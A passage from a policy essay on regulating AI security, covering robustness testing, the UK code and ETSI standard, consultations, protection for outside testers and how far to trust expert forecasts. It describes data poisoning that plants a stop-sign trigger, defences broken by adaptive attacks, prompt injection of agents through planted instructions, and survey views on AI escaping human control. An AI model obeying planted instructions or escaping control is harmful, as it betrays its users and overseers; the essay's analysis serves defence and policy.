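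That calculation also applies only to the methods the firm tried. MELON's failure showed that a defence can stop every attack in one test and very few in the next, so the auditor would need to know who ran the test, what they knew, how long they spent and whether they had broken comparable systems before. A test result also goes out of date when the company changes the model or somebody publishes a better attack. The draft European standard could help with this because it has a clause on which points in a system's life should trigger testing.

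Finally, the company could produce a **record of its design choices**. This might include the attacks the company considered, its reasons for rejecting adversarial training, and evidence that sensors in the road also detect stopped cars. The record can't prove that the camera software would resist any attack, or even that the engineers did what they wrote down.

However, it can point the auditor to claims that are easy to check. If the company says that the road sensors can close the lane by themselves, the auditor can cover the camera, park a car in the tunnel and see whether the lane closes. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. Here, a backup would protect drivers better than several more points of robust accuracy, because a printed pattern that fools a camera has no effect on a sensor under the road.

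I expect the auditor would learn most from the adaptive test and the check on the road sensors. The other figures would be useful mainly as warnings. For example, if the software had a robust accuracy of zero, the auditor should doubt that it would resist a determined attacker with a printer.

### Several measures at once

Three specialists at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security similarly argued that an adaptive attacker may get round any single published defence (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020, *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*). They concluded that developers must combine measures at several levels to reach even minimum security.

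They look beyond the model mainly because an attacker can interfere long before anyone uses it. They follow an AI system from planning through data collection, training and evaluation to operation. For instance, a developer may start from a network that someone else trained, and it may already contain a hidden fault. In one of their examples, a network trained on tampered data reads ordinary stop signs correctly, but reads one with a yellow sticky note as a 100 km/h speed limit. Ordinary test images would never reveal this, so the developer also needs to control and document where the data came from.

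The record since 2020 supports their claim about single defences, but it is less clear how much combining defences adds. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. Together they miss 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10% if they both miss the same attacks. An adaptive attacker will look for inputs that both filters miss, so the true figure is likely to be well above 1%.

An auditor should therefore ask for results on each layer separately as well as on the whole system. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, one layer was barely working, and this was visible only in the separate results. Measures of different kinds, such as a camera and a road sensor, are less likely to fail together than two filters trained on similar data.

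### Should the law require a result or a process?

A law can require a result, such as a maximum attack success rate, or a process, such as testing the system and keeping records. Article 15 does both. "Shall be resilient" describes a result, while the list of measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks describes a process. The draft standard mostly describes a process.

Requiring a result has the advantage of addressing what people care about. A company can't pass by filling in forms, and it can use the cheapest method that works. For this reason, car safety rules can set a maximum braking distance and leave the design of the brakes to the manufacturer.

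But unlike a wet road, an attacker looks for a system's weak points. Any published pass mark would also give companies a reason to raise their scores without making their systems more robust. If the law required 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, one of the networks described earlier would have failed without the MeanSparse filter and passed with it, although the filter didn't make the network any harder to fool.

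Marcus Comiter, then a doctoral student in computer science at Harvard, made the early case for requiring a process. In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, he argued that adversarial attacks exploit inherent limitations of AI methods, not bugs that a programmer could fix. He concluded that governments should make organisations prepare for attacks, since no technical cure was available.

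Comiter proposed "AI Security Compliance" programmes modelled on PCI, the security rules for businesses that handle card payments. Before deploying a system, an organisation would consider how someone might attack it and how bad the consequences would be. The organisation would then change its computer systems to make attacks harder, and write a plan for responding to one. Regulators would make compliance compulsory for government uses, for companies selling AI to the government and for high-risk private uses. It would be optional elsewhere, to avoid disrupting innovation.

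The AI Act later made a similar distinction between high-risk and other uses. The UK's voluntary code of practice and the ETSI standard based on it also focus on process.

Some of Comiter's urgency now looks overstated. The paper opens with a terrorist causing crashes by putting tape on stop signs, and describes the danger as widespread and "already here". Seven years later, public records contain few adversarial attacks, and RAND's tests showed how hard it can be to fool a distant camera with a printed pattern. But the proposal doesn't depend on attacks being common. Assessing the risk of each system would also be useful for showing some organisations that they have little to fear.

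Process rules would also address the lack of responsibility and monitoring that Mink's team found in companies. Requiring companies to put someone in charge and keep logs would be cheap, and an auditor could check compliance in an afternoon.

A company can comply with process rules while carrying out every step badly. Most of the thirteen defences that Tramèr's team broke would have met a rule that only required an adaptive test.

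Lawmakers could reduce this problem by specifying who tests a system and what the testers report. An outside team with a record of breaking similar systems is a better check than the designers. If the team also had to report the hours it spent, the number of attacks it tried and every attack that worked, an auditor could compare products without a fixed pass mark. This would be expensive, so it makes sense mainly for high-risk systems and the most capable models.

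Rules that require a particular result work better where ordinary software can enforce the limit. A regulator could require that a banking assistant never pay anyone the customer hasn't approved, because the bank can enforce that outside the model and an auditor can try to break it. It could likewise require that an agent never delete files or send data outside a company. It couldn't sensibly require that the banking assistant never be fooled by a forged email.

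## How do technical experts shape AI security policy?

Technical experts influence AI security policy most visibly when they comment on a draft text or test models for a government. In a British consultation in 2024, for example, a few respondents suggested a requirement that is now part of a European standard. Rules that changed because of an expert workshop are much harder to find.

Experts' participation in policymaking is easy to document because organisers name attendees and governments count the responses they receive. Showing that experts influenced a policy requires a text from before their advice, a changed version from after it, and some reason to think the advice caused the change.

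### The 2022 workshop on AI flaws

In July 2022, the research centre CSET and a programme at the Stanford Cyber Policy Center held a workshop on whether organisations could handle flaws in AI the way they handle ordinary software flaws. The participants included company security staff, academics who study attacks, lawyers and government officials. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring et al., 2023) presents the participants' conclusions. Seventeen people wrote the report, including some from Microsoft, NVIDIA, DeepMind, the US Department of Defense and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American computer systems.

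A supplier can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software by correcting the faulty code and sending out an update. A flaw in an AI model may have no faulty line to correct, because it comes from how the training program and the data interact. Removing it may mean retraining the model, which can be expensive and make the model worse at its normal job. If a company retrains often, or adapts one model for many devices, an attack on one version may not work on another.

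It can also be unclear what counts as a flaw. Someone who wears sunglasses in front of a facial-recognition camera may be trying to fool it, or may just be blocking the sun.

Even so, the participants thought the security industry's existing processes were broad enough for many AI flaws, and they didn't think AI needed a separate system. The industry already gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier, scores its severity and has a procedure for researchers to warn the supplier. But the participants warned that security teams would need extra training. They also expected companies to keep using some systems with known flaws and to concentrate on limiting the damage.

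Finding out how often attacks happen was a bigger problem. Most knowledge of AI flaws came from laboratories, security companies and firms that tested their own products. A company's security team might not recognise an attack on a model, and even if it did, the team had no trusted place to report the attack. Several participants from industry and government said they would benefit from sharing information regularly, but that bureaucratic, policy and cultural barriers prevented this.

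The participants disagreed about how much companies should disclose. Most supported telling people when a high-risk AI system affects them, but many opposed publishing every flaw. Withholding some flaws is easier to justify for AI than for ordinary software, because a company may be unable to fix an AI system's flaw after announcing it.

The report made eleven recommendations. The table compares four of them with later events.

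| Recommendation | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Extend existing security processes to AI | By 2026, public vulnerability databases held thousands of incidents that OWASP could use in ranking risks to language-model products |
| Set up ways to share information about attacks | In 2026, organisations were still asking the US government to help with this |
| US agencies should give concrete guidance on minimum security | NIST proposed specific controls for AI in August 2025, but they are voluntary |
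| Governments should provide test beds or enable audits | The UK announced a government institute to test advanced AI in November 2023 |

Three of the four have at least partly happened, though not necessarily because of the workshop. Governments had other reasons to act, especially after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The workshop report isn't among the 25 references listed in the new European standard on AI security.

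The participants may have had more influence than their report. Jonathan Spring, one of the organisers, worked at Carnegie Mellon University during the workshop and had moved to CISA by the time the report came out. Later in 2023, CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published the guidelines on which the UK based its code of practice. Ideas from the workshop could plausibly have reached the code through Spring, but that isn't evidence that any did.

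### How one requirement entered a European standard

In May 2024, the British government published a draft code of practice in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* and gave people 12 weeks to respond. The code was voluntary, but the government planned to use it as the basis for an international standard.

Experts had shaped the draft before the public saw it. Officials had used the 2023 guidelines and commissioned a risk assessment, reviews of existing research and a survey of 350 businesses that used AI or were considering it. Of the businesses surveyed, 47% had no security practices specifically for AI. The risk assessment collected 22 examples of attacks, only a few of which had happened outside research.

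The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 responses. About two-thirds came from organisations, including trade associations that each represented many companies. Of the roughly 39 individual respondents, only about 17 (44%) worked in cybersecurity or IT and about eight (20%) were academics, though organisations presumably consulted their own experts too.

The draft had a principle about designing systems for security, but it didn't require them to withstand adversarial attacks. It mentioned adversarial training only as something to consider. Of the 108 respondents who answered the question about this principle, 85% supported it and 66 added comments. The government then added a provision, using wording that it said "a few stakeholders" had suggested.

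Under the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), developers and operators "shall ensure" that AI systems can withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failures. The code is voluntary, so "shall" marks a requirement only for organisations that want to say they follow it.

The government took the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which published a version as a technical specification in April 2025. A full European standard followed in December, and ETSI (2025) kept the provision word for word.

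The requirement was missing from the draft and appeared after the consultation, and the government said the wording came from stakeholders. This is good evidence that they influenced the policy. But the government didn't name them or publish their reasons, so outsiders can't tell how much they knew about defending AI.

The provision is also hard to take literally, since no known defence withstands every adversarial attack. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of security, but this provision has no such qualification. Elsewhere, the code acknowledges that AI systems will remain at higher risk even with controls in place. A sensible company will probably read "withstand" as reasonable resistance to likely attacks, and will then have to decide which attacks are likely and how much resistance is reasonable.

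Respondents also weakened the draft's advice on testing. The draft had recommended red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, or another form of adversarial testing. Some respondents objected that the testing provisions were too prescriptive and that red teaming had no agreed international framework.

The provisions that replaced them require operators to test a system before deployment. They also recommend independent testers with relevant skills, but don't mention red teaming. The consultation therefore added a demanding requirement to resist attacks but made the advice on testing that resistance less specific.

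### What commenters could and couldn't change

techUK's *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2024) shows which kinds of comment succeeded. techUK is a trade association with more than 1,000 member companies, and most of those that contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code. They wanted the government to apply existing security standards to AI and then look for gaps. The government went ahead anyway, pointing out that 80% of those who answered the question supported its plan.

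Smaller objections were more successful. techUK said the term "data controller" would confuse people because it already has a meaning in data-protection law, and the government replaced it with "data custodian". techUK also pointed out that the design principle contained duties for developers but didn't list them among the people it applied to, and the government corrected this. Other respondents raised the same points, so the changes can't be attributed to techUK alone.

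The government was less careful in describing support for the code's level of detail. It wrote that a majority found the detail sufficient, but 45% did, while 32% disagreed and 23% were unsure. Many respondents on both sides asked for more guidance, so the government commissioned an implementation guide from Kainos, a technology company, and its own security officials reviewed each version.

Responding to consultations also takes time that many experts don't have. techUK warned that even large companies with their own policy teams were struggling with the number of proposals. An engineer at a small company, or a researcher whose job is breaking defences, is probably even less likely to comment on a draft code of practice.

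ETSI also consulted the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries. A catalogue entry for ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) gives 30 November 2025 as the end of the public enquiry. ETSI adopted the standard eight days later, on 8 December, which would leave little time for major changes.

In *A world first* (2026), ETSI credits a long list of contributors, including security agencies, companies and academics from around the world. The list does not show what any of these experts changed. The wording of the requirement to withstand attacks was the same in the final version as in the British government's submission.

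The standard may still have considerable reach because national bodies must adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards by 30 September 2026. However, it is separate from the unfinished cybersecurity standard for the AI Act, so following it does not create a presumption of compliance with Article 15.

### The American request for advice on agents

In January 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, asked the public how to secure AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI* lists the topics as threats, technical controls, ways to assess security, safeguards for deployment and research priorities. Responses were due by 9 March.

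The British government asked people to comment on a draft code, but CAISI didn't. This left experts freer to raise problems officials hadn't considered, but it makes their influence harder to trace because there is no draft to compare with a later text.

Respondents to CAISI's request for information on agentic security wanted different things. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents leading AI developers, described the field as "still nascent" in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026). It said agents were hard to test for vulnerabilities, and it welcomed rigorous guidance.

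The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, made two more specific proposals in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). One was a standard way to decide who gets access to AI with advanced hacking abilities. The other was a technical design for monitoring agents as they work, intervening when necessary and reporting incidents.

In May, CAISI published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which reports that commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that worries about security are slowing adoption. They also agreed that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They suggested that the government offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

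Much of this advice repeats what the workshop concluded almost four years earlier. The advice is more credible because a different group reached similar conclusions about a newer technology, but the repetition also suggests that the earlier recommendation on sharing information had achieved little.

The respondents' agreement is stronger evidence about the threats than about what the government should do. The tests of prompt injection described earlier support their view that agents create new risks. But companies that sell agents have a commercial reason to prefer guidance that reassures customers over rules that might delay a product. Guidance may still be the right choice, but officials shouldn't treat a preference for it as a purely technical finding.

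So far, the American request mainly shows that people participated. NIST proposed its security controls for agents five months before it asked for advice, so the responses can't explain why it started that work. They could still affect the final controls. If those included a reporting system like the one the Foundation for American Innovation proposed, for example, the case that the request made a difference would be stronger.

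### What experts inside government can do

Outside advisers can tell a minister that a model's safeguards are probably weak, but they often can't test the model before its release. A government institute can run those tests if the developer gives it access. The UK set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to evaluate advanced AI, do research and help others share information. Its staff can check a company's claims themselves, and their jailbreak tests have given officials evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's choice of attacks.

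Testing can also change a product quickly. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who also hijacked the agent could have used the flaws to take control of the user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day of hearing about them. This is clearer evidence of influence than most consultations provide, although the testers influenced a product rather than legislation.

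In-house experts can also help with ordinary policy work. An official who has tried to break a model can more easily notice that a proposed rule requires something impossible, or that a company objects to a test mostly because of its cost. That experience could have helped when someone suggested that all AI systems should withstand adversarial attacks. But government security specialists contributed to the British code, and the provision still went through.

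The institutes' main weakness is that they depend on the companies they test for access to models. When access is voluntary, a developer can decide which version to provide, how early, and how much testers may see. An institute might fear that criticising a company too publicly would lose it access to the next model. In January 2025, the British government said it would place binding requirements on the few companies developing the most powerful AI. Those requirements could reduce this problem if they included a duty to cooperate with testing.

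The institutes also focus on the most advanced models. This makes sense for risks such as biological weapons, but does little to help a recruiter who wants to know whether a CV-scoring product resists hidden instructions. Officials responsible for employment, transport or schools will need their own specialists or reliable outside testers.

### Legal protection for outside testers

Independent researchers find many of the flaws that policymakers later hear about, but some of their work may carry legal risks. The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it illegal to access information on a computer without authorisation. Musser and colleagues say it is unclear how this applies to many adversarial attacks. A person can jailbreak a public chatbot, for example, by typing a prompt into it, without breaking into a computer.

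Another part of the law covers damage to a computer, and it defines damage broadly enough to include impairing data or a system. A researcher who tricks an agent into deleting a file might therefore face more legal risk than one who gets a chatbot to write something forbidden.

The workshop's participants advised against new laws to punish attacks on AI. They thought malicious attacks were probably already illegal, and that a new offence could be broad enough to cover harmless behaviour. They preferred to see how courts applied existing law. That approach avoids making researchers' position worse, but it does not resolve the uncertainty they already face.

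The US Department of Justice had reduced the risk in May 2022, when it told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. However, the department can change this policy, and the policy doesn't stop a company from suing. Whether it protects someone who tests a model for biased or offensive answers is also less clear, since that may not count as security research.

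Companies can offer researchers protection by publishing a disclosure policy that permits testing and explains how to report a flaw. It is much harder to argue that a researcher acted without authorisation if the company permitted the test. Under the UK code, developers and operators shall publish a "clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy", and the ETSI standard repeats this. But the provision doesn't require the policy to permit testing or promise not to sue. A company might comply by giving researchers an address for reports without telling them whether they are allowed to look for flaws.

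In March 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre asked AI developers to adopt a "safe harbor", under which companies would promise not to sue researchers who tested models in good faith and followed disclosure rules, and not to suspend their accounts. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. The commitments were voluntary, so the signatures alone gave researchers no new protection.

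For researchers, account suspension may be a more common problem than prosecution. To test for jailbreaks, a researcher has to ask a model for things the developer forbids, and monitoring software may be unable to tell the researcher from an attacker. Developers can't exempt everyone who claims to be doing research, because attackers would claim it too. They could register researchers in advance, as some already do for users who need access to restricted capabilities, but then the company decides who may test its product.

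If only testers a company has approved can work without fear of losing their accounts, policymakers will hear less from the people most likely to embarrass the company. A registration scheme for testers, run by a government institute or a university, could reduce this bias if developers agreed to respect its decisions.

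## How far should policymakers rely on expert judgement?

Policymakers should rely heavily on technical experts' judgement about which defences work now, and more cautiously on their predictions about which will work later. Experts have no special authority to decide how much risk is acceptable, although that decision should take account of what they know.

A single piece of advice can mix test results, predictions and value judgements. Suppose a government department wants an AI agent to read emails from the public and update people's benefit records, and an adviser warns that the agent isn't safe enough. The adviser may mean that testers got it to follow a planted instruction last week, that attackers will probably do the same within a year, or that one wrongly altered record in 10,000 is too many. The department could repeat last week's test and wait a year to check the prediction, but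 no test could show whether one wrongly altered record in 10,000 is too many.

### What experts can and can't settle

Expertise helps most in judging what works now. An official who reads that a filter stopped every attack may not think to ask whether the attackers knew about the filter, but someone who has broken filters will. Others can rerun a successful attack, so it hardly matters who found it. A claim that a defence holds is harder to check, because its reliability depends on how skilfully people tried to break the defence.

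Predictions are less reliable, even from people who understand the present well. In 2020, Tramèr's team wrote that adaptive attacks couldn't be automated, which was a fair description of the tools of the time. By 2025, AI agents were breaking some defences on their own. An official who had read the 2020 statement as a prediction would have underestimated how easy attacks would become.

In his article on prompt injection, David C explains how language models mix instructions with data, which is a well-supported description of current technology. He also thinks there is a good chance nobody will ever fix the problem as thoroughly as SQL injection. This is a prediction, so a department that relies on it should expect to revisit it.

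Experts can also estimate how many benefit records an attacker might alter and how long staff would take to notice. But deciding whether faster payments for most claimants justify wrongly stopping payments to a few does not require knowledge of AI. Technical settings can hide this kind of judgement. A developer who chooses how strict to make a filter also decides how many legitimate users to turn away for each attack it stops.

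### One recommendation or a range of options?

Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, described different ways of advising governments in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. An "issue advocate" argues for one option, while an "honest broker of policy alternatives" sets out the range of options and their likely consequences so that policymakers can choose according to their own values.

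For the benefits department, the range might look like this:

| Option | What a planted instruction could do | What the department gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Staff read emails and update records | Nothing, because no model reads it | All the time the agent would save |
| The agent sorts emails and staff update records | Move an email up or down the queue | Most of the time saved |
| The agent proposes changes and staff approve them | Get a false change past a tired member of staff | Some of the time saved |
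| The agent updates records by itself | Alter records until somebody notices | Human checks before each change |

An advocate might tell the department to use the agent only to sort emails. That could be excellent advice, and Pielke accepts open advocacy, but he objects to advisers who present their preference as if science required it. For example, an adviser might say, "Prompt injection is unsolved, so the government can't use agents." The premise is well supported, but the conclusion ignores the options in which a fooled agent can do little damage.

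Setting out a range of options isn't completely neutral either. Someone who drew up that list could easily forget a fifth option, replacing emails with an online form that has fixed choices and nowhere to write an instruction. A group with varied backgrounds is less likely to miss it. Advisers also shouldn't pad the range with measures that have failed. If testers got past a filter every time, the adviser should say so plainly.

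### How accurate have forecasts been?

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks, including robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the scores for 30 June in each of the next four years. The table shows how accurate their first-year predictions were.

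| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| MATH, competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2, video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |

Robustness was the only benchmark where progress fell short of the forecast. The result was still within the range the forecasters thought plausible, whereas the MATH and MMLU results fell outside their 90% ranges. Models didn't reach the robustness score expected by mid-2022 until 2023. The highest score in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison is less than nine points above the 2022 result.

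One benchmark can't show that people overestimate progress on defences and underestimate progress on everything else. The forecasters missed the robustness score by a modest 3.8 points, and the size of an error can depend on luck. For example, the 50.3% result on MATH came out on the day the forecasts fell due. The previous best was about 7%, so if the researchers had published a day later, the forecast would have been slightly too high instead of far too low.

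Scores also depend on how many people are trying to raise them. Bunzel's comparison includes no robust model published after 2024, perhaps because progress has become harder or because many researchers have moved on to language models. The test may also change, since Bartoldson and colleagues want a new kind of attack that doesn't produce pictures people misread. Policymakers can't infer anything about jailbreaks or printed patches from a predicted CIFAR-10 score, however accurate the prediction is.

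The tournament also didn't test robustness specialists. Its forecasters were mostly outsiders, and the average prize was about $20 per question. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) later compared several groups' forecasts for MATH and MMLU. He judged that AI experts in another tournament had done better than its "superforecasters", who are generalists with strong records, and that both had done better than the Hypermind group. Steinhardt was also assessing his own forecasts, which he ranked near the top, though he had published them and his reasoning in advance.

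The AI experts still seemed overconfident. For each benchmark, they had named a 2024 score that they thought had only a 5% chance of being exceeded. A year later, the forecasting site Metaculus put that chance at about 15% for MATH and 30% for MMLU.

The experts' advantage didn't hold across the wider set of questions in the other tournament, which recruited 169 people in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their answers with what had happened by mid-2025 and finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that only 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by then, and that they ranged from AI benchmarks to renewable energy and nuclear weapons.

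This evidence gives officials little reason to assume that the person who best understands a defence can best predict how long it will last, although none of it measures how well anyone predicts attacks on AI systems. A department could ask both specialists and experienced forecasters a precise question, such as how likely an outside team with 100 hours is to get the agent to alter a record by June 2028. It could record the answers and check them against what happens.

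### Where expert advice goes wrong

Some designers who tested their own defences reported attack success rates near zero, but outside teams then broke the same defences almost every time. Independent adaptive tests are therefore the remedy with the strongest evidence. Outside testers have an incentive to find failures, because a broken defence makes a better paper than one that survived. This concern is reduced because designers can rerun the attack and usually accept the result. But if failed attacks go unpublished, policymakers will hear too little about defences that held. A government could avoid this by commissioning tests and agreeing to publish the results whatever the outcome.

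Experts who work for AI companies often know the most about how the companies' products behave, but their employers may profit if policymakers believe those products are safe. Academics and security firms have interests too, since funding and sales can depend on people taking a threat seriously. The usual remedy is to declare such interests, but this may not be enough.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had a better view. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and people didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. Estimating the value of coins is very different from judging AI policy, but the result suggests that officials should use declared conflicts of interest to decide which claims need an independent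 check, rather than assume they can correct for the bias themselves.

Researchers and practitioners may also disagree because they have different attacks in mind. A researcher may be thinking of the most capable attacker possible, while a company's security team may be thinking of the attacks in its recent logs. Each should state who the attacker is, what access they have and what they could gain. The department can then check its own records for that kind of attacker. There is little evidence on how well this settles disagreements, but it can expose them, as OWASP's comparison of votes with incident records did for prompt injection.

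Whoever chooses a panel's members can largely determine its advice. A senior member may also sway the rest, and "a serious risk" may mean 5% to one person and 50% to another. Structured elicitation addresses the last two problems. Each member privately writes down a probability and the reasons for it, the group discusses the differences, and members can then revise their answers.

Steinhardt offers some evidence that experts' formal forecasts are more accurate than their informal ones. The AI experts he talked to informally badly underestimated progress, while those who later entered a tournament, giving numerical forecasts for a small reward, did fairly well. He thinks the extra effort may explain part of the difference. But people who choose to enter a tournament may be better forecasters, and the two groups were predicting different results.

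No method of questioning experts can correct for who was left off the panel. Organisers can publish how they chose members, let several bodies nominate them and report the full spread of answers. If superforecasters are about as accurate as specialists, adding some to a panel shouldn't make its predictions much worse.

### The survey of 111 national security practitioners

A recent American survey shows how much the choice of people matters. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, questioned 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), published in September, reports the results. The Future of Life Institute supported the project as a partner. It has called for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

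The organisers sent 350 invitations through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and offered $150 for a completed survey. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years, and 93% had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy. Only 16%, or about 18 people, listed cybersecurity as an area of expertise.

When asked for the three greatest threats from AI to national security, 72% of respondents included "adversarial misuse". This means enemies using AI, for example to develop biological or cyber weapons, not attacks on AI systems. A smaller share, 39%, included cybersecurity vulnerabilities in AI systems, the option closest to the attacks discussed here.

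The respondents most often chose speed of response (59%), laws and regulation (48%) and coordination between government and companies (38%) as gaps in defending against AI threats. In written answers, several said the government couldn't test AI systems independently and depended on companies for expertise. One described the policy community as "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality".

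Yet the government's own specialists trusted testing more than any other safeguard. About three-quarters gave it four or five out of five for reducing catastrophic risks. If the written answers are right, testing is also the safeguard the government is least able to check for itself.

A separate section on cybersecurity had 42 respondents. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe them as mostly cybersecurity experts, which is hard to reconcile with the whole sample having only about 18 such experts. When asked whether operators could regain control of an AI system that goes beyond its assigned task on computer networks, 48% of respondents said that depended entirely on how the system was built, and none were highly confident that operators could.

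These are mainly the views of a policy community. Respondents reported their own familiarity with AI concepts, and the survey wasn't designed to test their technical knowledge. It can't show how common their views are even among national security officials, because the organisers didn't draw a random sample. The organisers acknowledge that people who already considered AI an important issue may be overrepresented. The funder's position justifies a close look at the questions and the invitations, but it isn't evidence that anyone distorted the answers.

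The organisers wanted to know what decision-makers believe, so this isn't a fault in the survey, but it affects how officials should use the results. People with ten years in government are well placed to judge whether their agencies have enough technical staff or can respond quickly. So their answers on readiness deserve more weight than their forecasts of what AI will do.

The forecasts also changed as people summarised them. Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%. The survey's web page, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, presents this as 33% of respondents expecting it to happen. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that Tkeshelashvili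 said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" it would. A minister who heard only one of these summaries would get a very different impression from one who saw the spread of answers.

One part of the survey did separate a prediction from a value judgement. It asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than ten million people by 2050, and how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for AI's benefits. Respondents had long experience of national security but disagreed about acceptable risk, with 35% setting the limit below 1%, 26% setting it at 5% or more, and 24% too uncertain to give one.

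The report's best-known finding combines the two answers. Only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions, and 61% of them (about 34 people) put the risk at or above their own limit. Of the 56, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit and 16% put it in the same range.

### Does relying on specialists leave out the people who get hurt?

Some critics argue that relying on specialists narrows the debate, because specialists tend to study what they can measure and invite people they already know. The people who would bear the harm, such as applicants rejected by a CV filter or women whose photographs Grok's users turned into sexual deepfakes, may have no say. They know what the damage was, even without technical knowledge. The survey has a similar gap. Its respondents named small operators of water, rural power and municipal systems as the most exposed targets, but it was aimed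 at national security specialists rather than the people who run those services.

Outsiders may also know facts that the experts have missed. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the British government restricted sales of sheep from the Cumbrian hills and expected the problem to pass in about three weeks. The last restrictions ended in 2012. Brian Wynne, a sociologist who interviewed the farmers, found that scientists had relied on how radioactive caesium behaves in clay soils, but the soils in the hills were acidic and peaty. The scientists had also ignored what the farmers knew about how hill sheep graze.

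Defenders of expert advice can reply that public discussion would not reveal whether a filter resists an adaptive attack. People at a public meeting who saw MELON stop every fixed attack might well have approved it, leaving those it was supposed to protect worse off. Open consultations don't necessarily include those people's views either, because trade associations have more time to respond than benefit claimants do.

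Policymakers have good reason to let specialists test an AI system's defences, but not to let them decide alone what counts as a failure. Testers at a benefits department, for example, might count every wrongly altered record equally. Claimants could tell them that a misspelt street name is a nuisance, while a payment stopped for a week can mean missed rent. If the department asked claimants before testing began, the specialists could concentrate on attacks that stop payments. A minister who answers to voters could then decide whether the remaining risk was worth the faster service the system offered.
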